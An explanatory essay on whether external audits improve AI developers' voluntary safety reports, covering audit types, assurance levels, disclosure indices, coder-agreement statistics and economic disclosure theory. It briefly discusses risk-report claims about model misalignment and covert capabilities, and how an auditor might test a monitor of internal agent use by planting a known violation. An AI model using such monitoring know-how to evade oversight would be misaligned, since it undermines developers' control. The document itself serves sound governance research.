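# Whether external audits raise the quality of voluntary safety disclosure by AI developers

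## Voluntary safety disclosure, external audits and four meanings of quality

Voluntary safety disclosure is information about risks and safeguards that an AI developer publishes beyond what the law requires. Most of it appears in documents that the developer writes about its own models. Readers outside the company can try the public product, but they cannot see the training runs, unpublished test results and internal incidents that many of the statements are based on. An external audit is a check of the company's claims, systems or controls by an independent outside body with access to non-public information.

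For decades, companies have paid outsiders to check their environmental and social reports, and researchers have studied the results. The practice is newer in AI. Developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also explains there that it does not publish some relevant information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It prefers to show that material to evaluators and have them publish their conclusions.

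### The documents

The oldest of the documents is the model card, which a group at Google led by Margaret Mitchell proposed in 2019. It is a structured description that a developer releases with a model, under headings such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". Its readers are mostly other developers. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) points out that engineers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, both write cards for the models they release and read cards for the models they build on. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has a current example, the card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images.

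A system card also covers the product and safeguards around the model. The large developers usually publish one when they launch a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) has sections on training data, the company's internal use of the model, its capabilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and safeguards. Customers, policymakers, investors, insurers and competitors all have reasons to read such a card. Ajeya Cotra reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers at AI companies study other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies handle practical problems such as monitoring.

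A safety framework is a policy in which a developer commits to testing for certain risks and taking certain steps when a model crosses a threshold. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8; the first dates from September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and the company's system cards use the framework's terms for its thresholds. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, states that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

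A risk report is a developer's published argument, with evidence, about how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic published the first one under version 3 of its policy in February 2026. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and is 186 pages long. The company issues a new one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report's chapter on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) sets out an argument in eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

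All four are first-party reports, meaning that the developer describes its own models, tests or safeguards. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a similar title, but its author is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

The documents also depend on one another. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and referred readers to the August Risk Report for the reasons. An auditor who corrects a claim in one document may therefore also correct the basis for a statement in another, and an error the auditor misses can carry over in the same way.

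### What people call an audit

People use the word "audit" for at least four activities, and they bear on a published document in different ways.

In one kind of external audit, called third-party evaluation, an outside body runs its own experiments on a model and reports how it behaves. Developers often print the results in their own documents. The contents list of OpenAI's Astra card, for example, includes sections on alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an evaluation company. Such tests add material to a card but don't necessarily correct the rest of it, because the tester may never look at what the developer has written about its own experiments.

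To check a claim in a developer's report, an auditor asks for the evidence behind it and judges whether the evidence supports it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an audit of this type. METR read a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

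An auditor of internal controls examines the company's procedures and tools. Anthropic's August report describes how the company monitors employees' and agents' internal use of its models. An outsider might audit that control by planting a known violation, then checking whether the monitor raises an alert and whether anyone acts on it. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) separated security audits and governance audits from tests of AI systems on these grounds.

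Certification of a management system is less closely tied to any particular model. A certifying body compares an organization's policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews with a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI or ISO 27001 for information security. A certificate shows customers that the company has a process of the required form, but it does not verify any figure in a system card, and a company can earn one without changing its disclosures.

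In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organization. They want a frontier AI audit to include both, with deep and secure access to non-public information. A researcher who tests a chatbot through its public website lacks that access, so the work is third-party evaluation but not auditing, however good it is.

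### How much assurance

Accountants use "assurance" to mean an independent practitioner's stated conclusion on information that someone else has prepared. The most familiar case is the audit of a company's financial statements, but practitioners also give assurance on other reports, such as environmental and social ones. AI safety documents would fall into this second group. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance.

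Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance. The practitioner interviews the staff who prepared the report, compares the figures with earlier ones and follows up anything that looks odd. The practitioner then states the conclusion negatively, roughly as "nothing came to our attention that suggests the report is materially wrong". For reasonable assurance, the practitioner traces figures to their source records and tests the controls that produced them, then gives a positive opinion that the report is correct in all material respects. "Material" means large enough to affect a reader's decisions, and "reasonable" means high confidence but not certainty.

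Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 97% of harmful requests. A practitioner giving limited assurance would ask the team how it arrived at the figure and compare it with the previous model's. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance would recompute the figure from stored logs, regrade a sample of the answers and look for test runs the team had left out. The limited check could easily miss omitted runs. Neither practitioner would be saying that a 97% refusal rate is safe enough.

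METR's conclusion on the August report takes neither of these standard forms, and the depth of METR's work differed between chapters of the same document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review's publication, though it made no redactions. A reader who knows only that METR reviewed the Risk Report cannot tell how thoroughly METR checked a given page.

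Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show such differences. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest level the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by it. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice in AI at level 1 and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

### Four meanings of quality

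A reader who calls one safety report better than another may mean that it covers more, is more specific, is more accurate, or is easier to believe. An audit can change any of these without changing the others.

Coverage is the share of relevant items on which a report contains any information. Puhlfürß and colleagues examined ten model cards, five that earlier researchers had praised and five for models then popular on Hugging Face. All ten had something on the quality of the data, training or results. Six included an assessment of the risks of using the model, one gave details of an audit, and none explained security measures against outside threats. These counts show which topics developers skip, but a vague line can count the same as a full page.

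Detail is how specific and reproducible the information on each item is. Cotra finds it lacking even in the leading companies' long reports, which rarely give enough detail for a competitor to copy a method. She considers the companies' claims about loss of control over AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than check those claims. An auditor could hardly show that a statement like "We apply robust safeguards" is false, so a developer can keep its error count low by writing vaguely.

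A disclosure is accurate if its statements are true. On September 22, 2026, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Such a correction is a restatement. OpenAI had run the earlier evaluations with the wrong configuration, so the original scores were wrong even though they covered the topic and were specific.

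Credibility is whether readers believe the report. Audits are meant to address a problem that Brundage and colleagues describe. A company knows its own systems but has a conflict of interest, and outsiders who may not share that conflict often lack the access they need to judge. If readers trust the auditor, an audit can raise credibility without changing the report's text. It can also lead readers to believe a report more than they should. Apollo Research listed false confidence and "safety washing", a show of safety without the substance, among the possible failings of audits.

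An invented sentence from a system card shows how these qualities can move in opposite directions:

> We tested the model for dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cyber-attack, and it stayed below our threshold in all three.

An auditor asks for the test records. Those for biology and cyber-attack bear the sentence out. The chemistry tests turn out to have used an earlier version of the model, and the launch is too close to repeat them. The developer changes the sentence:

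> We tested the model for dangerous capabilities in biology and cyber-attack, and it stayed below our threshold in both.

The audit has improved accuracy by replacing a false statement with a true one. But coverage has fallen from three topics to two, and readers of the final card cannot tell that it once included chemistry. Credibility may well rise, because the developer can now say that an outsider checked the card. A researcher who awards a point per topic would conclude that the audit did harm, while one who counts errors would conclude that it helped. The effect depends heavily on how the developer responds to the auditor's finding. It could instead have kept chemistry in and added that the tests used an earlier version, which would have improved accuracy and detail without reducing coverage.

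### The causal question

Saying that an audit improved a developer's report means comparing it with a report that was never written, the one the same developer would have produced without the audit.

Let Q₁ be the quality of a developer's report on a particular model when an auditor checks it, and Q₀ the quality of the report the same developer would have published about the same model, at the same time, without an auditor. The effect of the audit is Q₁ − Q₀. Each meaning of quality has its own Q₁ and Q₀, and only one of the two can be measured for any given report.

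The tempting substitute is to compare developers that have audits with developers that do not. The difference between the two groups' average scores is the sum of two parts:

- the average of Q₁ − Q₀ among the audited developers, which is the effect of the audits;
- the average Q₀ of the audited developers minus the average Q₀ of the unaudited ones, which is a difference that would exist with no audits at all.

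The second part is the selection effect. For example, a developer with a large safety team might score 70 out of 100 without an audit and 73 with one, while a developer with a small team and no auditor scores 40. The simple comparison shows a gap of 33 points, of which the audit contributed 3 and the selection effect 30.

There is good reason to expect such a gap among AI developers. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies passing rigorous audits will gain an advantage in winning contracts. If so, the companies that expect to pass have the most to gain from volunteering. Experts also worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, the power to request outside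 review of risk reports. The trust had not used this power when the August report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Selection can also make audits look worse than they are in a simple comparison, because a developer that has just had a damaging incident may hire an auditor to win back trust.

Comparing one developer's reports over time controls for whatever is constant about that developer, such as a long habit of openness, but not for what changes along with the audit. Anthropic went through five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, revising some of the thresholds that its risk reports address, and it also released new models. Any of these changes could explain a difference between two successive reports.

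Comparing a pre-review draft with the final text gets closer, since both come from the same developer and cover the same model. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February report, and expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public text anticipated in the updated review. Even a pre-review draft is not quite Q₀ if its writers knew that a reviewer would read it, because they may have taken more care than usual from the start. The changes between draft and final text would then understate the audit's effect.

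## How a content-analysis index turns a report into a score

To compare audited and unaudited reports, a researcher has to give each one a number. Accounting researchers usually do this by content analysis, in which readers called coders sort the contents of a text into categories by fixed rules. The list of items they look for is called a disclosure index, and a report's score is the sum of the points it earns on those items.

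Two researchers can apply this method carefully and still rank the same companies differently. In *Does Designing Environmental Sustainability Disclosure Quality Measures make a difference?*, Helfaya and Whittington (2018) examined how much such rankings can differ. They used seven ways of scoring the environmental reporting of 74 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, for the 2010–11 financial year.

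### Building the index

The researcher starts by listing what a good report should contain. Helfaya and Whittington's list has 32 items under six themes, including environmental policy, energy and raw materials, and climate change. They compiled it from earlier studies and from the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, an organization that publishes standards for sustainability reports. Much of the result depends on this list, because a company gets no points for a topic the researcher left out, and a topic split into four items counts four times as much as a topic with one.

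Coding rules define what earns a point. Suppose an index for AI safety reports has an item on protecting models from theft, and a report contains the sentence "We take the security of our models seriously". That sentence would earn the point under a lenient rule that counts any mention of the topic, but not under a strict rule that requires the report to name at least one protective measure. In presence scoring, which the Foundation Model Transparency Index uses to score AI developers, the coder gives an item 1 if the report has the information and 0 if it does not. In detail scoring, the coder uses a longer scale, for example 1 for a general statement, 2 for a specific description and 3 for figures.

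The researcher also has to decide which unit coders count and which documents they score. Studies of the volume of disclosure count words, sentences or pages. Helfaya and Whittington chose fractions of a page because a word count misses graphs, tables and pictures, although page counts vary with type size and layout. They scored only stand-alone corporate responsibility reports, whereas Moroney, Windsor and Aw (2012), in *Evidence of assurance enhancing the quality of voluntary environmental disclosures*, also used annual reports and websites to compare companies with and without assurance. The choice of documents would matter for AI developers, who often explain in a risk report what a system card only summarizes. A researcher who scored only the card would mark some information as missing even though the developer had published it elsewhere.

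Coders then practise on a small set of reports. Helfaya and Whittington piloted their scheme on 20, in line with earlier advice that coders need about that many to become reliable. The pilot showed where the rules were unclear, and they wrote further rules for those cases.

In the main round, two or more coders ideally score each report independently. They then compare their scores and settle differences by discussion, or let a third coder decide. The researcher should calculate the rate of agreement from the coders' original scores, because the settled scores no longer contain any disagreement.

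The last decision is how much each item counts. Equal weights treat every item as equally important, which is rarely plausible. Most readers probably care more about a developer's test results for biological weapons than about its energy use. Unequal weights depend on somebody's judgement. For one of their seven measures, Helfaya and Whittington derived the weights from a questionnaire answered by 86 people who prepare company reports and 177 who use them. Other respondents, such as campaigners or insurers, might have produced different weights.

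With these decisions made, the score of a report is

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢmᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score the coder gave item i, mᵢ is the highest possible score on that item, and wᵢ is its weight. Both sums include only the items that apply to the company, so a perfect report scores 1 however many items apply. In presence scoring with equal weights, every wᵢ and mᵢ is 1, and S is the share of applicable items that the report covers. Lajmi and Paché (2020), in *Relevance of voluntary environmental and social reporting in the French context*, used this version for French listed companies. Their index has 42 items (19 social, 14 environmental and 9 on sustainability), and they divided each company's total by the number of items relevant to it.

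### Two invented companies

Alder and Birch are invented AI developers, each with a safety report. A coder scores each report on eight items, giving each item from 0 for no information to 3 for figures. The three items on dangerous behaviour count double.

| Item | Weight | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tests of biological capabilities | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tests of cyber-attack capabilities | 2 | 1 | 3 |
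| Tests for misalignment | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring of internal use | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Protection of the model from theft | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Incidents since the last report | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Presence score, equal weights | | 7/8 = 88% | 5/8 = 63% |
| Detail score, equal weights | | 8/24 = 33% | 13/24 = 54% |
| Detail score, weighted | | 11/33 = 33% | 21/33 = 64% |

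Alder scores higher on presence because its report has at least a sentence on seven of the eight topics. Birch scores higher on detail because its report gives figures or specifics on every topic it covers. Scoring for detail reverses the order, and the weights then widen Birch's lead. Either ranking is defensible, since a reader worried about model theft would learn little from Alder's report and nothing from Birch's. The presence score measures only coverage, while the detail score combines coverage with detail. An audit that led Alder to drop its vaguest sentences and add figures to the rest could therefore lower its presence score and raise its detail score.

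Reversals like this depend on companies trading breadth against detail, which real companies do not always do. Helfaya and Whittington compared a presence score with a detail score on the same 32 items for 74 companies. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.992, where 1 means an identical order, and 67 companies moved by five places or fewer. One likely reason is that most companies gave figures for nearly everything they covered. Covered items averaged 2.80 on a scale that ran up to 3, so differences in detail could do little to change the order. This pattern may not hold for AI safety reports, if Cotra is right that developers' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify.

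The denominator can also change a ranking. An index that Al-Tuwaijri, Christensen and Hughes published in 2004 divides the total detail score by the number of items the company covered, not by the number it could have covered. On that measure Alder gets 1.1 out of 3 and Birch gets 2.6. A developer that published a single figure and nothing else would get a perfect 3. Seven of the British companies tied for first place on this index. One of them, the insurer Legal & General, came joint 31st on plain coverage and 51st on the measure with questionnaire weights.

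Across the seven measures, 40 of the 74 companies had a gap of at least 30 places between their best and worst ranks. GlaxoSmithKline had the largest gap, ranking joint first on the Al-Tuwaijri index and 68th by the share of its report devoted to the environment. Some companies, such as the property company Hammerson, ranked high on nearly every measure. For the many whose rank depended on the measure, saying that one company reports better than another means little unless the researcher also explains how the score was built. A finding that audits improve disclosure is more convincing if it holds under several measures, especially if the researcher chose them before seeing the results.

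### Three generations of indices

Wiseman published one of the earliest environmental indices in 1982. Its 18 items fall into four groups: economic factors (such as spending on pollution control), litigation, pollution abatement and other environmental information. An item earns 3 points for monetary or quantitative information, 2 for specific information without figures, 1 for a general mention and 0 for no mention, so the maximum score is 54. *Determinants of Environmental Reporting Quality in Malaysia* (Sulaiman, Abdullah and Fatima, 2014) reports that Wiseman applied the index to annual reports from 1972, 1974 and 1976 by 26 of the largest US companies in environmentally sensitive industries. The disclosures were vague and incomplete, and rarely included figures.

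Other researchers reused the index or adapted it, in some cases expanding it to 39 items. Reuse makes results from different years roughly comparable. In 1996, Fekrat, Inclan and Petroni scored 168 companies in 18 countries with Wiseman's index and concluded that reporting had not improved significantly in the previous 14 years. But most of the companies were different from those scored earlier, so changes in reporting practice are hard to separate from differences between the samples.

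From the 2000s, many researchers took their items from the Global Reporting Initiative's guidelines. This makes the choice of items depend less on the researcher's judgment, and readers can look up what each item means. But companies that follow the guidelines organize their reports around much the same list that the researcher uses to score them, so part of a high score may reflect the use of a template. If companies that buy assurance are also more likely to use the guidelines, the index will favour them even if the assurance changed nothing.

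*Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) also started from the guidelines but divided its 45 items into two kinds. The 29 hard items cover information that outsiders could check and a poor performer would find difficult to imitate, such as emissions figures or spending on environmental technology. The 16 soft items cover claims any company can make, such as a statement of its environmental vision. In an AI developer's report, a refusal rate given with the number of test prompts would be hard information, and "safety is central to everything we do" would be soft.

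Clarkson and colleagues' point scale heavily favours hard information, which can earn 79 points, compared with 16 for soft information. Ten performance indicators, including energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions, account for 60 of the hard points, with up to six points each. A company gets one point for giving a figure and more for comparing it with earlier years, its own targets or the industry average. These comparisons help readers judge the figure, which on its own can look good or bad depending on what they assume is normal.

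Clarkson and colleagues applied the index to 191 companies in the five most polluting US industries and found that companies with better environmental performance disclosed more. Wiseman had found no relation between performance and disclosure. The two studies also used different samples, periods and measures of performance, so the better index may not explain the different results. In 2011 Clarkson and colleagues reported that, among 51 Australian companies, those with worse environmental performance disclosed more.

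### Whether coders agree

An index is of little use if the score depends on who reads the report. Klaus Krippendorff, a scholar of content analysis, distinguished three kinds of reliability in coding. Coding is stable if the same coder gives the same scores on a second reading, reproducible if different coders give the same scores, and accurate if the scores match a standard, such as those an expert would give. Coding can be accurate in this sense even if the company's statements are false.

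The simplest measure of reproducibility is raw agreement, the share of decisions on which two coders gave the same score. It can overstate how reproducible the scores are. If nearly every report in a sample covers nearly every item, two coders who marked most items "present" without reading the reports would agree on most decisions.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

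κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder kept using "present" and "absent" at the same rates but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each check ten reports for ten items, making 100 decisions apiece. Both mark 85 as present and 5 as absent, and they disagree on the other 10, with each coder marking 5 of those as present. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each coder marked 90 items as present, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is mediocre. If they had instead agreed on 45 items as present and 45 as absent, with the same 10 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Observed agreement is 0.90 in both cases, but kappa is lower in the first because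 there were few absent items on which the coders could show that they could tell absent from present.

Kappa in its basic form counts all disagreements as equally bad. That suits presence scoring, but on a scale from 0 to 3 a disagreement between 2 and 3 is much less serious than one between 0 and 3. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the disagreement into account:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores that different coders gave the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores paired at random from the whole set. Researchers choose how to measure disagreement, and for numerical scales they often use the squared difference, so scores of 2 and 3 have a disagreement of 1, and scores of 0 and 3 have a disagreement of 9.

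If one coder scores four items 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a second scores them 0, 1, 3 and 3, they differ by one point on one item. Dₒ is 1/4, Dₑ is about 3.39, and alpha is 0.93. If the second coder gives 3, 1, 2 and 3 instead, they still disagree on only one item, but by three points, the most the scale allows. Dₒ rises to 9/4, Dₑ is about 2.54, and alpha falls to 0.11. Raw agreement is 75% and kappa is 0.67 in both cases. Four items are far too few for a real test, but the example shows why a study with a detail scale should report more than kappa. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing scores. Krippendorff recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80.

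Helfaya and Whittington avoided disagreement between coders by having one coder do all the scoring after the pilot. This makes it more likely that the same sentence was scored the same way in every report, but it doesn't show whether another coder would have given the same scores. They reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84, which indicates that their seven measures tended to rise and fall together across companies, not that coders agreed. The value could be high even if the coder misread an item in the same way in all 74 reports.

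Random coding errors mostly add noise, which makes a real effect of audits harder to detect. Bias is more dangerous because it can make the study find an effect that doesn't exist. For example, a coder who sees an auditor's statement at the front of a report may score the rest more generously. To guard against this, researchers can remove the statement and the auditor's name before coding starts.

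### What the score leaves out

Even perfect agreement between coders does not make an index a good measure of quality. Coders check a report against a list, not against the company's records, so they can measure coverage and some kinds of detail but not accuracy. If an auditor had caught the error in OpenAI's HealthBench scores before publication, the Astra card would have been better but its index score would have been the same. Hard items have the same limitation, because a coder awards the points for a figure that outsiders could check, whether or not anyone has checked it.

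A high score is also poor evidence that a company behaves well. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) combined 16 studies covering 2,672 companies and found an average correlation of about 0.01 between environmental disclosure and environmental performance, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the studies had found a positive relation and others a negative one, and differences in how they measured disclosure did not explain the disagreement. The average may hide a more complicated pattern, since two studies found that both the best and the worst performers disclosed more than companies in the middle. These findings do not show that the reports were false, because a heavy polluter can earn a high score by describing its pollution fully and truthfully.

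Some indices award points for the audit itself, which makes them circular as a test of whether audits improve reports. Helfaya and Whittington's preferred measure, which uses questionnaire weights, gives 15% of the total for third-party assurance. If two companies published the same text, the one with an assurance statement would score 15 points more out of 100. This is defensible if the aim is to reflect what readers value, because assurance may well make a report more credible to them. Clarkson and colleagues' index also gives points for independent verification, in a category called credibility. A researcher who wants to know how an audit affected the rest of the report has to remove such items first.

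Length can also inflate a score, because a long report has more places where an item might appear, even if the extra pages are mostly padding. Among the British companies, the number of pages about the environment had a correlation of 0.73 with the number of items covered. Researchers usually control for length, in effect comparing audited and unaudited reports with the same number of pages. But if a developer adds ten pages on its test methods because an auditor asked for them, controlling for length can remove the improvement the researcher hoped to measure. It makes more sense to publish the result with and without the control and, where a report from before the audit exists, to use its length as the control.

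Coders have to judge whether an item is "not applicable", and the final score does not show that judgement. Alder's report does not mention incidents, either because there were none or because Alder did not disclose them. If the coder decides that the item does not apply, Alder's presence score rises from 7/8 to 7/7 without any change to the report. Coders can guard against this by treating an item as inapplicable only when the report or another source gives a reason. Alder could have earned the point by stating that it had recorded no incidents. Where doubt remains, the researcher can calculate the score both ways and see whether the ranking changes.

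Once an index or the guidelines behind it are public, a company can also write a sentence for each item, which improves its coverage much faster than its readers' knowledge. Separate subscores for hard items help because those items require actual data, and a rise in the soft score alone is a warning sign. But a company can still leave out unflattering figures. An auditor or consultant who knows the guidelines well may help a company learn the items faster, so a higher score after an audit could partly reflect better knowledge of the list.

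Machine scoring makes some of these checks easier. A researcher can give a language model the coding rules and have it score thousands of pages, then repeat the exercise with different weights, stricter rules or the assurance statements removed. People still need to score a random sample independently, so that the researcher can calculate kappa or alpha between the human and machine scores. The researcher should also check the model's errors separately for audited and unaudited reports. Audited reports may use more technical or standardized language, and they would gain extra points if the model matched that language to the items more readily.

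## What theory predicts an audit will do to disclosure

A company that publishes a safety report by choice can leave out whatever would embarrass it. Economists have theories about why it might include embarrassing information anyway, and these lead to fairly definite predictions about audits. Many accounting researchers and sociologists have a different view of why companies buy audits, and they expect much less from audits.

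### When silence looks like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples after the sale. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by revealing the true number, even when it is low.

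Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains it with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the average among the silent is 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then gains by revealing, and once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45. This repeats until almost nobody stays silent.

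In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) got the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but not misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any withheld information is very unfavourable. The result holds if communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing.

AI safety reports often fail these conditions. Outsiders usually cannot check the claims, and some claims are too vague for anyone to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who boasts of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. When quality is too costly to verify, Grossman's seller offers a warranty against something buyers will notice, such as a car breaking down. An AI developer could similarly promise compensation, but no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

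Readers may also not know whether a developer has a result to disclose. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, analysed this case in 1985. Suppose test results range evenly from 0 to 100, disclosure is free, and readers see a 50% chance that a developer never ran the test. In Smith's version of the model, developers that ran it stay silent if they scored below about 41, because readers partly attribute their silence to the lack of a test. If the chance of no test falls to 20%, the cut-off falls to about 31. Once an auditor confirms that the test took place, readers can no longer attribute silence to the lack of a test, even if the auditor doesn't publish the result.

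### The disclosure-cost threshold

In 1983 another accounting theorist, Robert Verrecchia, added a cost of disclosure. This can be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the damage when competitors use it. In the version Smith teaches, a company of quality x discloses only if x is at least a threshold T, where

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

The left side is what a company exactly at the threshold gets by disclosing, which is its quality minus the cost c. The right side is what readers think a silent company is worth, which is the average quality of all companies below the threshold.

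If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average quality of developers below the disclosure threshold T is T/2, so T = 2c, where c is the cost of disclosing. With a cost of 10, developers below 20 stay silent and readers value them at 10. A developer at exactly 20 gets 10 whether it stays silent or discloses, since disclosing yields 20 minus the cost of 10. With a cost of 25, half of all developers stay silent, and at a cost of 50 or more nobody discloses.

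Developers as a group lose from this arrangement. If none could prove anything, readers would value each at 50. If they can disclose at a cost of 10, only those above 60 end up better off, and the average value after costs falls to 42 because four-fifths of developers pay to disclose. Smith points out that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Some opposition to audits may therefore come from developers with respectable safeguards.

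Higher costs should reduce disclosure, but the evidence from companies is mixed. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) offers an explanation. It assumes that readers interpret reports with some error, so a weak company that discloses may pass for a stronger one. Small costs may then deter no one. At higher costs there can be two equilibria, and in the one with more disclosure, raising the cost increases disclosure further. In that equilibrium, only companies with very bad news stay silent, and others pay to avoid being mistaken for them. The model could explain why many large companies buy environmental and social ratings that critics call expensive and unreliable. If the model is right, the spread of AI audits will not by itself show that they are informative.

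### Adding an audit

An audit makes more claims checkable, which favours disclosure. But it also takes money and time, and the auditor may find claims that the developer cannot support.

Take a developer whose draft report makes ten claims, six of them with good evidence. It has also left out two well-supported findings that would help competitors. The values below are invented points:

- A claim that readers fully believe is worth 10.
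- An unaudited claim is worth 6, because readers expect six in ten to have good evidence.
- The audit costs 2 per claim in fees and staff time.
- Publishing either of the sensitive findings costs 7 in lost advantage.

Without an audit, the developer publishes the ten claims for a total of 60 and withholds the sensitive findings, because each would bring in 6 − 7 = −1. With an audit, readers believe what the developer discloses, so a supported claim brings in 10 − 2 = 8 and a sensitive finding brings in 10 − 2 − 7 = 1. The developer therefore publishes both, disclosing more than it would without an audit.

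The auditor will not pass the four unsupported claims as they stand. The developer can delete them or run the missing tests, which would cost 3, 6, 10 and 14. Assuming the tests turn out well, a test is worth running if it costs less than 8. The developer therefore runs the two cheapest tests and deletes the other two claims. The final report has ten claims, as the draft did, but all ten now have evidence.

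If the auditor arrives just before launch, running the missing tests also delays the product. If the delay adds 7 to the cost of each test, the developer deletes all four claims and publishes the other eight. The developer has more reason to run the tests if readers notice gaps, for instance because every developer reports on the same list of topics. If each gap costs the developer 4, a test is worth running at any cost below 12. The report then has eleven claims after an early audit and nine after a late one.

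A developer can also avoid testing a claim by making it vague. If a claim reworded so that no auditor could fault it is worth 3, the developer in the early audit runs only the cheapest test and makes the other three claims vague. The report then covers all twelve topics, but three of them only vaguely.

If the developer can only test or delete claims and faces no penalty for gaps, it would not at first buy an early audit, because its report would be worth 57 with the audit and 60 without it. A developer with evidence for all ten original claims would get 82 with an audit, so it buys one, and the purchase signals quality. As such developers leave the unaudited group, readers trust the remaining reports less. Once an unaudited claim is worth only 5, the first developer buys an audit too. This creates a selection effect, because the early buyers are the developers that already had the evidence.

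Companies also decide how much to find out. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) models a seller that designs its own tests and pays to have the results certified. If the certification fee is too high, the seller learns nothing. Readers are better off with a low fee than with no fee, so the cheapest audit is not necessarily the best for them.

### Audits for appearance

According to legitimacy theory, companies need public acceptance, so a company under criticism publishes more about itself to keep or regain it, whether or not its conduct has improved. The companies with the worst records might then disclose the most, whereas in Verrecchia's model the best companies disclose. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) cite two studies in which companies with higher toxic emissions relative to sales disclosed more about the environment, the opposite of what Clarkson and colleagues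 found in 2008.

The same motive can lead a company to buy an audit. Auditing has grown rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, spreading from finance into medicine, teaching and the environment. Power's *The Audit Society* attributes this growth to political demands for accountability. Power worries that auditors often check an organization's paperwork and control systems but not the underlying work, so the organization can respond by producing better paperwork. An AI developer could, for example, write an excellent procedure for reviewing dangerous-capability tests, pass an audit of the procedure, and keep running weak tests.

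Power (2019) does not think this is inevitable, and concludes in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that accounting and auditing may also add value.

A company that wants the appearance of an audit has good reason to keep it narrow. It could ask an auditor to verify three of the forty claims in a report, then announce that the report had "external assurance". Readers who skip the scope statement may trust all forty. Farooq and de Villiers, in *How sustainability assurance engagement scopes are determined*, interviewed reporting managers and assurance providers in Australia and New Zealand. They found that providers offered flexible scopes, and a preliminary service called pre-assurance, at the start of a new engagement. A narrow first audit could therefore be a sensible step towards a fuller one. But they also found that assurance seemed to add less value over the years,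 which affected the scope, and they suggest that regulators may need to fix the scope.

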